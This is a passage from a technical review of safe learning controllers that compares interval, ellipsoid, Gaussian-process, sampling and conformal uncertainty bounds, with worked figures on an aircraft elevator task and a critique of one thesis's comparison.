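The third step above turns a box into an ellipsoid, which always adds volume. The smallest ellipsoid containing an *n*-dimensional box with half-widths *b* has the shape matrix *n*·diag(*b*²) and passes through all the corners. It has about 1.6 times the area of the box in two dimensions, 4.9 times the volume in four, and 249 times the volume in ten.

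For a single limit, the width matters more than the volume. The ellipsoid extends √*n* times as far as the box along each axis, so with four state variables an altitude uncertainty of 10 feet becomes 20 feet. The controller pays this factor on the new uncertainty at every step. (Both papers by Koller and colleagues print the shape matrix as √*n*·diag(*b*), which is a misprint. For four equal half-widths above 0.5, that ellipsoid would not contain the box.)

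Adding ellipsoids of different shapes loosens the bound somewhat more. For example, when a circle of radius 0.1 is added to an ellipse with half-widths of 1 and 0.1, the exact sum has half-widths of 1.1 and 0.2. The formula gives 1.105 and 0.304, which is about 50% too wide in the narrow direction.

Ellipsoids work better than interval boxes when the system rotates. A circle around Moore's rotating square has 1.6 times the square's area and stays that size however often the square turns, whereas the interval box grows with every turn.

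Ellipsoids can also represent the tendency of two variables to rise and fall together. Suppose pitch angle and angle of attack are each uncertain by 1° either way, but nearly always deviate in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.95 in the shape matrix *Q*. The aircraft's rate of climb depends on their difference. A box allows one to be 1° too high while the other is 1° too low, which makes the rate of climb uncertain by 10.5 feet per second either way. The ellipsoid excludes that case and reduces the uncertainty to 1.7 feet per second. Checking a limit on any weighted sum of the variables takes one short formula. The sum's largest value over the ellipsoid is its value at the centre plus √(*aQa*ᵀ), where the row vector *a* holds the weights.

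Zonotopes have both of these advantages and represent boxes exactly, but the number of generators needed to describe them grows over time. Describing an ellipsoid for the aircraft always takes 14 numbers.

### What the Gaussian process costs

With four state variables, mapping an ellipsoid forward takes a few hundred multiplications, including those for approximating an eigenvalue. An interval step for a linear model of the same size takes 32. Both are fast, but the Gaussian process is slow because its formulas involve every data point. With *N* points, fitting takes on the order of *N*³ operations, each variance on the order of *N*², and each mean about *N*.

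| Data points | Fitting one Gaussian process | One variance | Variances for four state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.4 million | 22,500 | 90,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 million | 4 million |
| 6,000 | 216 billion | 36 million | 144 million |

A controller that records ten points a second collects 6,000 in ten minutes. Updating a fit of *N* points with one more takes only about *N*² operations, but computing the variances still gets slower with every point.

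Even 150 points can be too many for the elevator controller. To check every sequence of five deflections, it must predict 1,364 steps, even if it computes shared beginnings only once. At a billion multiplications a second, computing the variances takes about 0.12 seconds, longer than the control period of 0.1 seconds. Interval steps for the linear model would take about 0.04 milliseconds. The comparison is a little unfair because the interval program is given its bounds. An interval program with learned bounds would have to compute the same variances.

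Koller and colleagues use an optimiser that gradually adjusts a plan instead of trying every sequence. It still has to evaluate the variances along the plan at each iteration, which they found accounted for most of the computation. They expected that carefully optimised code could run in real time but reported no run times.

### Using fewer data points

The simplest way to limit computation is to discard data. Koller and colleagues kept at most 150 points, choosing those with the largest variance, which are the most informative. The result is still an ordinary Gaussian process, and its confidence bound remains valid as long as the selection doesn't depend on the measurement noise. With less data, however, the margin is wider.

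*Sparse approximations* summarise the data with a smaller number *M* of representative points. Fitting then takes on the order of *NM*² operations, and computing each variance takes about *M*². With 6,000 data points and *M* = 100, a variance takes 10,000 operations instead of 36 million. But the confidence bound applies to the exact mean and variance, so to keep the guarantee, the engineer has to bound the approximation error and add it to the margin. Some simple approximations are especially risky because their variance shrinks towards zero far from the representative points, where uncertainty about the system is greatest.

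An engineer can also replace the kernel with a fixed list of basis functions and learn only their weights. The amount of computation then depends on the number of functions rather than the amount of data. The guarantee holds only if the true dynamics are a combination of these functions, or if there is a separate bound on whatever they miss.

### Planning a way back

Koller and colleagues built the ellipsoids into *SafeMPC*, a form of model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. SafeMPC accepts a plan only if every ellipsoid along it stays within the limits and the last one lies inside a region where a known backup controller keeps the system safe. If the optimiser finds no acceptable plan at the next step, SafeMPC continues with the previous plan and switches to the backup controller when that plan ends. SHERPA also falls back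 on a stored backup, but it looks for backups by random search instead of starting with a known controller.

The first test was to keep a simulated pendulum upright with limited torque. The prior model had too low a mass and no friction, and 25 initial measurements came from the safe region. Koller and colleagues varied the length of the return plan from one to five steps and measured how much the controller learned about the dynamics. With one step, the controller could barely leave the safe region. Four steps worked best, because with five the last ellipsoid was often so large that it restricted exploration, at least until the controller had collected more data.

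SafeMPC can also make a second, longer plan, the *performance plan*, which uses ordinary probabilistic predictions to pursue the task, while the return plan only has to be safe. Both plans start with the same action. Koller and colleagues prefer this to a filter that picks the safe action closest to the learner's proposal, and they give an example where the filter fails. A system can move left, stay or move right. The best reward lies to the left, which is forbidden, and a smaller one lies to the right. The filter always replaces "left" with "stay", the closest safe action, so the system never collects the smaller reward.

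The extended version tests SafeMPC with both plans on a simulated cart that balances a pole while driving along a rail. The cart had to stop 0.4 units before the end of the rail without dropping the pole. Each method had eight episodes of 50 steps to learn, repeated six times, for 48 runs per setting. The competing controller used the same kind of learned model but limited the probability of failure only approximately, and it had no return plan. The cost in the table is the accumulated squared distance to the goal in the final episode, averaged over successful runs.

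| Length of performance plan | Failures without return plan | Cost | Failures with SafeMPC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 42 of 48 | 282 | 0 of 48 | over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 5 of 48 | 164 | 0 of 48 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 9 of 48 | 153 | 0 of 48 | 163 |

With 15 steps, SafeMPC did the task almost as well as the unsafe controller. Its return plan in these runs was only two steps long, so the ellipsoids had little time to grow. The ellipsoids may also not fully explain SafeMPC's safety record. Koller and colleagues suspect that the competing controller failed with long plans because its optimiser sometimes found no solution and the controller had no fallback.

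The backup controller's design also used the true equations of the cart, an advantage that a real controller would lack. Having no failures in 144 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of about 2%.

### Learning the dynamics well enough

SafeMPC's theorem covers safety but doesn't guarantee that the controller will ever learn enough to do its task well. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) proved that a controller can achieve both without being reset to a starting position.

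The controller keeps a set of all the models that fit within the confidence bounds so far. It only carries out plans that are safe for every model in the set and end in a known safe region. Among these, it looks for a plan that at least one model predicts will reach a poorly known state. If the real system follows that prediction, the controller learns something at that state. If it doesn't, at least one of the model's predictions along the way was wrong, so the measurements are still informative.

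The controller therefore gains information from every such plan, and Prajapat and colleagues derive an upper limit on how many plans it needs. Halving the tolerance for model errors raises that limit at least fourfold. The noise also sets a minimum tolerance that more data cannot reduce. For systems in which nearby states drift apart, the analysis depends exponentially on the length of the plan.

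The practical version, SageDynX, explores only where better knowledge could improve performance on the task, and it replans as soon as it has new data, without first returning to the safe region. Prajapat and colleagues tested it on a simulated drone with six state variables, which had to follow a heart-shaped path in a steady wind, and a simulated racing car with four. In both tasks, they compared the vehicle's position over time with its position under a controller that knew the exact dynamics. SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much deviation as either of two alternatives, one that never updated its model and one that explored first and then pursued the task.

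Computing one sequence of actions for the car took an average of 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor with a small graphics card, which would fit within the elevator controller's 100 milliseconds. This speed comes from drawing a limited number of functions from the learned model and requiring one plan to be safe for all of them, not from using ellipsoids. For the drone, the learned model consisted of only 21 basis functions.

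The proof for this sampling method requires stricter limits to account for functions the software didn't sample. Prajapat and colleagues left this margin out of their experiments and adjusted the number of samples until the coverage was good enough. Like Koller's choice of *β*, this makes the tested controller less cautious than the one in the proof.

### Learning the probability of staying safe

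Both of these methods propagate uncertainty through a model one step at a time. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) avoids that calculation for systems with continuous random disturbances of unknown and possibly state-dependent strength. Its method runs a policy many times, counts how often the system is inside the safe region at each moment, and learns the probability of being inside as a function of the policy's parameters and time.

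The formulas and the confidence bound are almost the same as those for a Gaussian process. The method tries a new policy only if the lower bound on its probability of being safe is high enough. A second learned function gives the probability that the system ends in a state from which it can start again. Among the policies that pass both tests, the method picks one whose predictions are still uncertain. To begin, it needs one policy already known to be safe.

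In the experiment, a simulated vehicle moved in a square region 20 units wide, where disturbances were strongest around one point. Each policy consisted of two directions of acceleration followed by a return to the centre. The method ran 1,000 iterations in just under 32 minutes on a laptop, or about 1.9 seconds each, including the simulations. The learning doesn't have to fit within the control period because it all takes place between runs.

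Brogat-Motte and colleagues then checked the predicted safety probabilities for 1,000 policies. The mean squared error was 0.002 when training had no safety requirement, but 0.70 when it required a 90% probability of safety, which is far worse than guessing 50% every time. This is probably because the learned function returns to zero far from its data, so it rates unexplored policies as unsafe even when they are harmless. That mistake is safer than the reverse, but it leaves the controller with few policies to choose from.

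Their safety requirement also applies to each moment separately, so even with a 90% requirement, most runs could leave the region at some point. Under Koller's definition, every one of those runs would be a failure.

The method also needs a lot of data. The experiment estimated probabilities from 200 simulated runs. Testing 1,000 policies on a real vehicle with 200 runs each would take 200,000 runs, or 46 days of continuous driving if every run lasted the maximum 20 seconds. The theorem may require even more runs, since in the case that Brogat-Motte and colleagues work out, the number of runs per policy must grow with the cube of the number of iterations.

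## A direct comparison on an aircraft elevator task

In a 2019 master's thesis at Delft, Nunes replaced the interval predictions in Mannucci and colleagues' tile-based controller with Koller's ellipsoids. This seems to be the only published work that tests both methods in the same controller. The ellipsoids were no safer than the intervals, and they were over ten times slower with the one score whose run time mostly reflects the predictions. But the test has several flaws, some of which affect the conclusions.

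### One controller, two kinds of prediction

The comparison uses the four-variable aircraft and 12 candidate commands described earlier. Nunes ran 100 flights for each combination of score and prediction method, drawing the elevator's strength at random from within 5% of its nominal value before each flight. A flight counted as successful if it lasted 600 steps of 0.1 seconds.

Two of the scores come from the earlier work. The operative metric averages the safety values of the predicted tiles, and the proximity metric favours tiles near those already visited. Nunes added a third, *ProxOp*, which switches between them. A simulated sensor warns when the aircraft comes within 30 feet of an altitude limit or 6° of a stall limit. ProxOp uses the operative metric during a warning and the proximity metric otherwise. The opposite arrangement did worse in Nunes's trials.

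Nunes also tested ProxOp on the quadrotor task, using only intervals because the ellipsoids can't represent the quadrotor's discrete pitch setting. ProxOp completed 28% of flights, compared with 99% for the operative metric and 7% for the proximity metric. Nunes recommends ProxOp when an engineer doesn't know which metric suits a task, because it beat the worse metric on both tasks.

### Success rates

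The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the advantage of intervals over ellipsoids on the elevator task, calculated from the 100 flights in each condition.

| Score | Completed with intervals | Completed with ellipsoids | Advantage of intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operative | 54% | 11% | 31 to 55 points |
| Proximity | 90% | 85% | −4 to 14 points |
| ProxOp | 88% | 81% | −3 to 17 points |

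Only the operative metric shows a clear difference. The other two differences could easily be due to chance. Pooling their results gives 89% against 83%, with 200 flights per condition, but a gap this large would still appear about one time in twelve if there were no real difference. Nunes would have needed about 700 flights per condition to reliably detect a real difference between 90% and 85%.

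With the proximity metric, flights using ellipsoids lasted slightly longer on average (574 steps instead of 571), although fewer lasted the full minute. The flights that failed must therefore have lasted longer, about 43 seconds on average instead of 31. The same holds for the other two scores.

The proximity metric suits this task because it discourages change. Mannucci and colleagues explain that once the aircraft has started a gentle descent, the controller favors actions that keep it in that familiar condition. They gave altitude the highest weight, 6, compared with 4 for pitch angle, 2 for angle of attack and 1 for pitch rate, which limits the drift. In one run the aircraft still sank to the edge of the known safe region after about 27 seconds and then failed. In another it stayed within 1° of level flight for the whole minute, which was safe but explored little.

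### Time per decision

Nunes measured run times on a laptop processor, an Intel i5-8250U.

| Score | Intervals | Ellipsoids | Share of the 0.1-second control period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operative | 0.334 s | 0.493 s | 334% and 493% |
| Proximity | 0.000656 s | 0.0095 s | 0.7% and 9.5% |
| ProxOp | 0.736 s | 0.486 s | 736% and 486% |

Only the proximity metric is fast enough to fly with, and it is fast enough with either kind of prediction. Nunes concludes that the ellipsoids increase the run time "slightly" for all three scores, but the measurements don't support this. With ellipsoids, the operative metric took about half as long again, ProxOp became a third faster, and the proximity metric became more than ten times slower. (The exact factor is uncertain. The total run time divided by the number of steps gives 0.00094 seconds for the proximity metric with intervals, not 0.000656, so the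 slowdown is about tenfold by the totals and fourteenfold by the printed figures.)

The proximity row best reflects the time needed for the predictions, because most of the computing time for the other two scores goes to other work. Their slowest part, according to Nunes, is a nested loop that updates the safety value of every tile within the sensor's range. Nunes doesn't give the number of tiles, but with the 25 divisions per variable that Mannucci and colleagues used, about 65,000 would be in range at once. The number is that high because the sensor limits only altitude and angle of attack, so every combination of pitch angle and pitch rate counts. At 0.334 seconds per step, that is about 5 microseconds per tile.

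Much of this work is avoidable. Tiles with the same altitude and angle of attack always receive the same safety value, except for those the aircraft has visited. A program could store the values in a table of 625 cells, keep the visited tiles in a separate list, and update about 100 cells per step. Changing from intervals to ellipsoids does not shorten this loop.

The 0.736 seconds for ProxOp with intervals is hard to explain. ProxOp updates the same tiles as the operative metric and then applies only one of the two metrics, so it should take no longer than the operative metric's 0.334 seconds. With ellipsoids, the two take almost the same time. The apparent speed-up of ProxOp therefore probably comes from an unusually slow interval run.

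The interval times may also leave out the interval arithmetic, because Nunes describes computing the transitions before the flight, as in the original method. Including it would add only about a millisecond at the speed of *immrax*, because the 12 commands share their first steps and need only 20 interval steps in total.

### What each model knew

Nunes gave the interval model the true bounds on elevator strength. The ellipsoid model started from the nominal equations and estimated the error. Nunes considers the ellipsoid model's main advantage to be that an engineer can use it without knowing the bounds.

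The estimate was much simpler than a full Gaussian process. Before each flight, the program put the aircraft in its starting state, applied a random deflection for one step and recorded the prediction error. It did this 50 times, then used the same mean and covariance of the errors for every state and action in the flight. These repeated resets are possible in a simulator but not in a real flight. The program also avoided the variance calculations that took most of the time in Koller and colleagues' controller, so the measured slowdown comes from the ellipsoids and would be larger with a full Gaussian process.

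On this task the shortcut does little harm, because the error depends only on the deflection, not on the state. If the error grew near stall, measurements in level flight would be useless. The shortcut also discards information. The simulated sensors have no noise, so one deflection is enough to determine the elevator's strength exactly, and a model that used this information would have no uncertainty left.

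The comparison doesn't simply favour intervals, because the interval model always allows for a 5% error, whereas the ellipsoid model measures the particular aircraft's error, which averages 2.5% if all strengths are equally likely.

### Misreading the size of an ellipsoid

To find which tiles an ellipsoid covers, Nunes's controller takes the eigenvalues of the shape matrix *Q* as the lengths of the semi-axes. Under the thesis's own definition of an ellipsoid, which matches Koller's, the eigenvalues are the squares of those lengths. The controller therefore treats a semi-axis of 0.1 as 0.01, which is ten times too short, and a semi-axis of 3 as 9, which is three times too long. Even the correct lengths would not give the set's extent in altitude or pitch, because an ellipsoid's axes are usually tilted. The extent from the center along a state variable is the square root of that variable's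 diagonal entry in *Q*.

Nunes also copied the misprinted formula √*n*·diag(*b*) from Koller and colleagues. If the program follows the printed formulas, the two mistakes cancel for a new ellipsoid, because √*n*·*b* is its correct half-width. They stop cancelling when the program adds ellipsoids. Five equal contributions multiply the half-width by 5 but the eigenvalue by 25, so after five steps the set looks five times too big.

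This may help explain why results were much worse only with the operative metric. Its score depends on which tiles the ellipsoid covers, so an ellipsoid of the wrong size changes the score. The proximity metric mainly uses the centre of the set and subtracts a penalty for its size. With a linear model and a constant error estimate, that penalty is the same for all four deflections held for the same time. Apart from any separate check for fatal tiles, the ellipsoid's size therefore affects only the choice between longer and shorter commands. The similar results for the proximity metric are thus weak evidence that ellipsoids and intervals predict equally well.

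### Baselines that don't match

Nunes replicated the interval experiments from a doctoral thesis, *Safe Online Robust Exploration for Reinforcement Learning Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Mannucci, 2017). The 2016 paper describes the same task with the same limits, deflections and commands, but its results are very different.

| Task and score, with intervals | Completed in 2016 | Completed by Nunes |
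|---|---|---|
| Elevator, operative | 15.7% | 54% |
| Elevator, proximity | 22% | 90% |
| Quadrotor, operative | 100% | 99% |
| Quadrotor, proximity | 44% | 7% |

On the elevator task, the proximity metric differs by 68 points between the two interval versions and by 5 between Nunes's interval and ellipsoid versions. Some unreported detail of the program evidently affects the metric far more than the choice between intervals and ellipsoids. That detail may be the number of tiles or the proximity weights, neither of which Nunes gives for this task.

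Units are another possible cause. If the elevator coefficient −0.1137 is in degrees per second squared per degree of deflection, full deflection changes the pitch rate by less than half a degree per second squared. An aircraft that holds full deflection from level flight then takes over 15 seconds to reach an altitude limit, and it never stalls. But in 2016 random commands ended the flight after six seconds on average. That fits if the coefficient gives radians instead of degrees, which makes the elevator 57 times as strong. Full deflection then changes the pitch rate by about 26° per second squared.

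If Nunes's program worked in degrees throughout, the task was much easier than the original. By a rough calculation, about nine flights in ten would then finish with random commands, as many as with the proximity metric. It is unclear from the thesis which version Nunes simulated, and it reports no elevator flights with random commands, which would have shown which one it was.

### What a fair repeat would hold fixed

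A fair repeat would use the same tiles, weights and commands for both methods, and fly each method once at every randomly drawn elevator strength. Both predictions should start from the same set of possible states and use the same bound on the error. The simplest way is to give both programs the same learned bound, so that only the shape of the set differs. A second pair of runs could give both programs the true 5% tolerance.

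A repeat of the experiment should time the predictions separately from the tile updates and count how often the true state falls inside the predicted set. Nunes reports only survival and run time, so we can't tell whether the ellipsoids were too small or too large.

The repeat also needs a harder test of uncertainty. Even with the stronger elevator, a 5% change in its strength shifts the altitude by less than 0.05 feet and the angle of attack by less than 0.2° over the longest command. A tile in the 2016 version covers 6.4 feet of altitude and 1.08° of angle of attack, so a controller that ignored the tolerance and predicted a single state would choose nearly the same actions. The repeat should include that controller as a baseline, along with random commands.

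Later tests have each covered only part of this comparison. Shen and Chou compared plain intervals with tighter bounds but did not include a Gaussian process. Intervals have also become fast enough for more demanding planners. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) uses intervals to compute a full reachable set for every sampled plan while the machine is running.

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test of the ellipsoids. It compared Koller's ellipsoids with functions sampled from the learned model, on a simulated car making an evasive lane change, and did not test intervals. The ellipsoids grew exponentially within 14 steps, or 0.84 seconds, and beyond that they became too large to compute. The sampled predictions covered the whole manoeuvre of 51 steps,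 about three seconds. In the elevator task, Nunes's longest command lasted five steps and the model was linear, so the ellipsoids had little opportunity to grow in this way.

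## Replacing intervals with sampled models and conformal bounds

Boxes and ellipsoids grow because each calculation has to cover a whole set of states, whereas a simulation follows a single state. Prajapat and colleagues' sampled predictions therefore stayed usable for all 51 steps of the lane change, while the ellipsoids became too large after 14. But a finite number of simulations can miss a failure, so the engineer has to know how many are enough.

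### Testing one action by simulation

To check one elevator command, a controller can draw an elevator strength and a sequence of gusts at random, then simulate the flight to see whether the aircraft stays within its limits. It does this *N* times with independent draws and accepts the command only if every simulated flight was safe.

If the command really fails with a probability above *ε*, each simulation is safe with a probability below 1 − *ε*, and all *N* are safe with a probability below (1 − *ε*)ᴺ. To keep the chance of accepting such a command at or below *β*, the engineer needs (1 − *ε*)ᴺ ≤ *β*, which means

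*N* ≥ ln(1/*β*) / −ln(1 − *ε*)

*ε* limits how often the command may fail, and *β* limits the chance that a command with a higher failure rate looks safe because of lucky draws. For *ε* = 1% and *β* = one in a million, *N* is 1,375. Lowering *β* to one in a billion raises *N* only to 2,062, but lowering *ε* to one in a million raises it to about 13.8 million. For 99% safety over a minute of 600 decisions, a controller needs an *ε* of 1 in 60,000 at each decision, and therefore about 829,000 simulations.

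### Why the number of state variables does not matter

The derivation uses only whether each simulation was safe, so 1,375 simulations are enough for both the four-variable aircraft and the six quadrotors with 72 variables.

Testing a controller on sampled models estimates how likely failure is, rather than finding the worst case. Suppose a system has ten uncertain parameters and fails only if all ten lie in the most harmful tenth of their ranges. If the parameters are independent and uniformly distributed, that happens on average once in ten billion draws. The simulations will almost certainly miss this combination, but the claim that failures are rarer than 1% is still true. An interval method has to cover the combination and would reject the action. Unlike interval methods, sampling requires the engineer to assume a probability distribution. If all ten parameters deteriorate together,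 for example because of ice, failure is far more likely than the engineer assumed and the claim may be false.

Each simulation still takes longer for a larger system. The table gives the number of multiplications for one time step of a linear system, as in the earlier comparison of interval methods.

| Method | 4 variables | 10 variables | 72 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 32 | 200 | 10,368 |
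| Zonotope with 5*n* generators | 336 | 5,100 | 1.9 million |
| 1,375 simulations | 22,000 | 137,500 | 7.1 million |

By this count, sampling takes more computation than a zonotope until the system has about 275 variables. For a linear model, replacing intervals with sampling takes a lot of computation. Sampling is more useful when the equations are strongly nonlinear, because it works with any simulator and its predictions don't get looser with time. The simulations are also independent, so they can run in parallel on a graphics processor.

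On the elevator task, the 12 candidate commands need 20 simulated steps in total, as they did with intervals. At a billion multiplications a second, 1,375 simulations of all 12 commands take less than half a millisecond, while 829,000 take about 0.27 seconds, or nearly three control periods.

### Choosing an action on the same samples

The formula assumes that the engineer chose the action before drawing the samples. A controller that tries many actions on the same samples may pick one that passed by luck. An action that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 simulations, so on average about five of 100 such actions will pass. An optimiser makes this worse because it searches for actions that barely pass.

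If there are only a few candidates, the engineer can divide *β* by the number of candidates. For *ε* = 1% and *β* = one in a million, this raises *N* from 1,375 to 1,622 for 12 commands and to 2,065 for all 1,024 sequences of five deflections.

An optimiser that adjusts continuous values has infinitely many candidates. *Scenario optimisation* is a theory for this case. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use its rule that

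*N* ≥ (2/*ε*)(ln(1/*β*) + *d*)

where *d* is the number of values the optimiser can adjust. With the same *ε* and *β*, a plan of five deflections needs 3,764 samples and a plan of 50 needs 12,764. The number now depends on the size of the plan, though still not on the size of the state. The rule also requires a convex problem, in which any mixture of two acceptable plans is acceptable too. Flying around an obstacle is not convex, because the average of a path to the left and a path to the right goes straight through it.

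Smith and colleagues avoid this by optimising only one value at a time. In a simulated race between two drones, with 12 state variables in total, they drew pairs of nearby starting states, recorded how far apart the trajectories drifted, and used the largest drift as the safety margin of a learned policy. They used 158 samples for *ε* = 10% and *β* = 0.1%, but 66 would have been enough. The largest of *N* draws is too low a margin only if all *N* fall below the true 90% level. The probability of this is 0.9ᴺ, which drops below 0.1% at *N* = 66.

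In flight, their controller also draws fresh starting states around the edge of the certified region and shrinks a ball until every simulation started inside it succeeds. Over 500 starting states, it won the race safely more often than any method they compared it with. The average decision took 125.6 milliseconds on a desktop computer with an RTX 4080 graphics card, longer than the 100-millisecond control period. The sampling step took 47 milliseconds when it ran, and the planner that takes over outside the certified region took 158. Smith and colleagues add that their percentages apply to the starting states they sampled, not to those the drone meets in the race.

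The engineer can also optimise a plan by any method and then test it on fresh samples. Because the plan is fixed before the test, the formula for a single action applies again, and the test needs 1,375 samples instead of 12,764. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) finds that such a test can greatly reduce the number of samples, especially when they take little computation to produce. If the plan fails, the controller needs a new plan and new samples, and each retry uses up part of *β*.

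### Using every recorded flight

Fresh samples are cheap in a simulator but not when each one is a recorded flight. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a procedure that doesn't set any data aside for the final test:

1. Start with a rough initial design and an empty training list.
2. Find the recorded case that the current design handles worst, and add it to the list.
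3. Redesign the controller using only the cases on the list.
4. Repeat until the design works for every case that is not on the list.

The unused cases then serve as the test. They are not an independent sample, because the procedure looked at them when it chose the training cases, but the theorem accounts for that. If *k* of *N* cases ended up on the list, the failure probability is at most *ε* with confidence 1 − *β*, where *ε* solves

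*β* · P(*X* > *k*) = *Nε* · P(*X* = *k*)

and *X* is the number of failures in *N* independent trials that each fail with probability *ε*. With 10,000 cases, 20 of them on the list, and *β* = one in a million, *ε* is about 0.56%. The design method can be anything, including a neural network, and the problem doesn't have to be convex.

In one test, Paccagnan and colleagues used 2,000 simulated final states to estimate where a vibrating system with two state variables ends up. They ran each method 20,000 times at 99% confidence. On average, Pick-to-Learn guaranteed that at most 3.4% of new final states would fall outside its set, which by the formula means fewer than 40 cases on the list. For an equal guarantee, the typical Pick-to-Learn set had an area of 0.362, compared with 0.406 when they held back data for a test and 0.410 with conformal prediction (described below).

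In a second test, an unmanned aircraft with six state variables had to reach a target in gusty wind without hitting obstacles. The competing method puts an interval around the probability of every transition between regions and plans for the worst combination. With 50 recorded gust sequences, it guaranteed an average success rate of 38%, while Pick-to-Learn guaranteed 64%. Pick-to-Learn used the same planner for its redesigns, but with narrower intervals, because its guarantee doesn't depend on them.

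Even 64% is far too low for an aircraft. With so few flights, no design could get a high enough guarantee, because the formula gives only about 87% even if the initial design already handles every other case. The procedure must also replay each recorded gust sequence with each new design, which requires a model of the aircraft. Paccagnan and colleagues report no run times, but they point out that a redesign can start from the previous one and that the early rounds use very little data.

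### Sampling models of one real system

These guarantees apply to a system drawn at random from the engineer's distribution, whereas a learning controller flies one particular aircraft whose dynamics are unknown but fixed, and were not drawn from that distribution.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws whole functions from a Gaussian process, each a complete guess at the dynamics. With enough draws, at least one guess is probably within a small distance *ζ* of the true dynamics everywhere. A policy that is safe for every guess is therefore safe for that one, and a small extra margin covers the remaining distance to the real system.

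The number of guesses follows from the same formula as before, with *ε* replaced by a lower bound *p* on the chance that a single guess is close enough:

*p* = exp(−*n*(*B*²/2 + *φ*(*ζ*)))

Here *n* is the number of state variables, *B* limits the norm of the unknown error, as it did for the ellipsoids, and exp(−*φ*(*ζ*)) is the probability that a randomly drawn function stays within *ζ* of zero. A claim about one fixed system takes many more draws than a claim about a random one. The number of draws again depends on *n*, and grows exponentially with it. If *B* is 1 and *φ*(*ζ*) is 2, a 99% chance of having a close guess takes 54 draws for one state variable, about 101,000 for four and about 330 billion for ten.

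Vignola and colleagues used 30 draws in their experiments. They call the theoretical number a conservative worst case and report that far fewer draws are enough in practice. Their experiments therefore test the algorithm without its guarantee, as did those of Koller and colleagues, who used a smaller *β* for the ellipsoids.

Before each trial, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost below the limit for every sampled model. The policy must also visit states where the model is uncertain enough for the controller to learn something. Exploration ends when no safe policy visits such states, because there is little left to learn. A policy is "safe" if the expected total cost of a trial stays below the limit, so an individual trial may exceed it.

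In simulation, the controller had to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. It stayed within the limits in every trial over five repetitions and came close to the best possible reward. A variant that checked only the average model broke the limits in both tasks. Each experiment took less than 90 minutes on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The version in the main experiments drew a new random error at every time step instead of following one function throughout. This is faster, but the theorem does not cover it.

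### Ensembles of neural networks

An *ensemble* provides sampled models with less computation. The engineer trains several neural networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to differ elsewhere. The computation per prediction doesn't depend on the amount of data. Five networks for the aircraft, each with two layers of 256 units, take about 340,000 multiplications per time step. Computing the variances of a Gaussian process takes more than that once there are about 290 data points.

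Vignola and colleagues used five networks on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. The controller ran 60 times a second. Its input included past measurements and commands to cope with delays. This made 45 numbers in all, too many for a Gaussian process to handle easily. The car started with 25,000 recorded time steps from a safe but suboptimal policy and then learned over 75 trials, repeated three times. It stayed within the limit, which allowed light contact with the tyres, and earned more reward than the starting policy. A version that averaged the five cost predictions had collisions that incurred higher costs. The method checked the networks against each other during training, between trials.

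Vignola and colleagues say that this version is a heuristic with no guarantee. The disagreement between networks does not bound their error, because they share their data, structure and training method and so can make the same mistake. If no recorded flight came near stall, for example, all five may extend the straight line of lift against angle of attack and make the same wrong prediction.

Five networks would be too few even if their mistakes were independent. Suppose the true value were distributed like the prediction of a sixth network trained in the same way. It would be equally likely to have any rank among the six values, so a third of the time it would be the lowest or highest and fall outside the range of the other five. Reducing that to 1% would take 199 networks. In a test on the cart and pole, however, five networks were enough to stay safe, and adding more widened the margin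 to the limit but slightly reduced performance.

### Measuring the error instead

*Conformal prediction* uses the past errors of any model, including an ensemble, to bound its next error. The engineer records the prediction errors on *n* flights not used in training, sorts them, and uses one of the largest as the bound. To cover the next error with probability 1 − *α*, the engineer takes the error with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 99 flights and *α* = 10%, that is the 90th smallest.

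The proof uses the same ranking argument as the ensemble. If past and future errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next error is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of 99 past errors. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, as long as the next flight resembles the recorded ones. That condition may not hold for a controller that keeps learning, because learning changes how it flies.

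In flight, the controller only adds a stored number to each prediction, which takes less computation than any other method in this report. In the simplest version that number is the same everywhere, so it is too large in level flight and too small near stall. Dividing each recorded error by the disagreement of an ensemble helps, because the bound is then wider where the ensemble disagrees more, with its overall scale set by the recorded errors.

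The main burden is collecting data. For 99% coverage, the rank must not exceed *n*, so the engineer needs at least 99 flights, and with exactly 99 the bound is the largest error on record. A backup lasting 50 steps needs a bound at every step. The simplest way to combine them is a *union bound*, which splits the allowed 1% chance of failure into 50 parts of 0.02%. Each step then needs at least 1/0.0002 − 1 = 4,999 errors, each from a different flight because errors within one flight depend on each other. At ten steps a second, that is about seven hours of flying. A plan for a whole minute would need 59,999 flights of a minute each, or almost 42 days.

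It is better to score each flight by its largest error over all 50 steps, after scaling the errors so that the late steps don't dominate. Then 99 flights are enough again, plus some more to choose the scaling.

The 99% is an average over all the sets of flights the engineer might have recorded. With 99 flights, there is a 37% chance that the engineer's particular bound covers less than 99% of future flights. The engineer needs 459 flights to be 99% confident of reaching that coverage, and 1,375 to cut the chance of falling short to one in a million. The last figure matches the one from the simulation test because the two methods are closely related. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) shows that conformal prediction and a form of scenario optimisation that discards some samples have parallel guarantees and produce identical sets.

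### Conformal intervals in a reachability check

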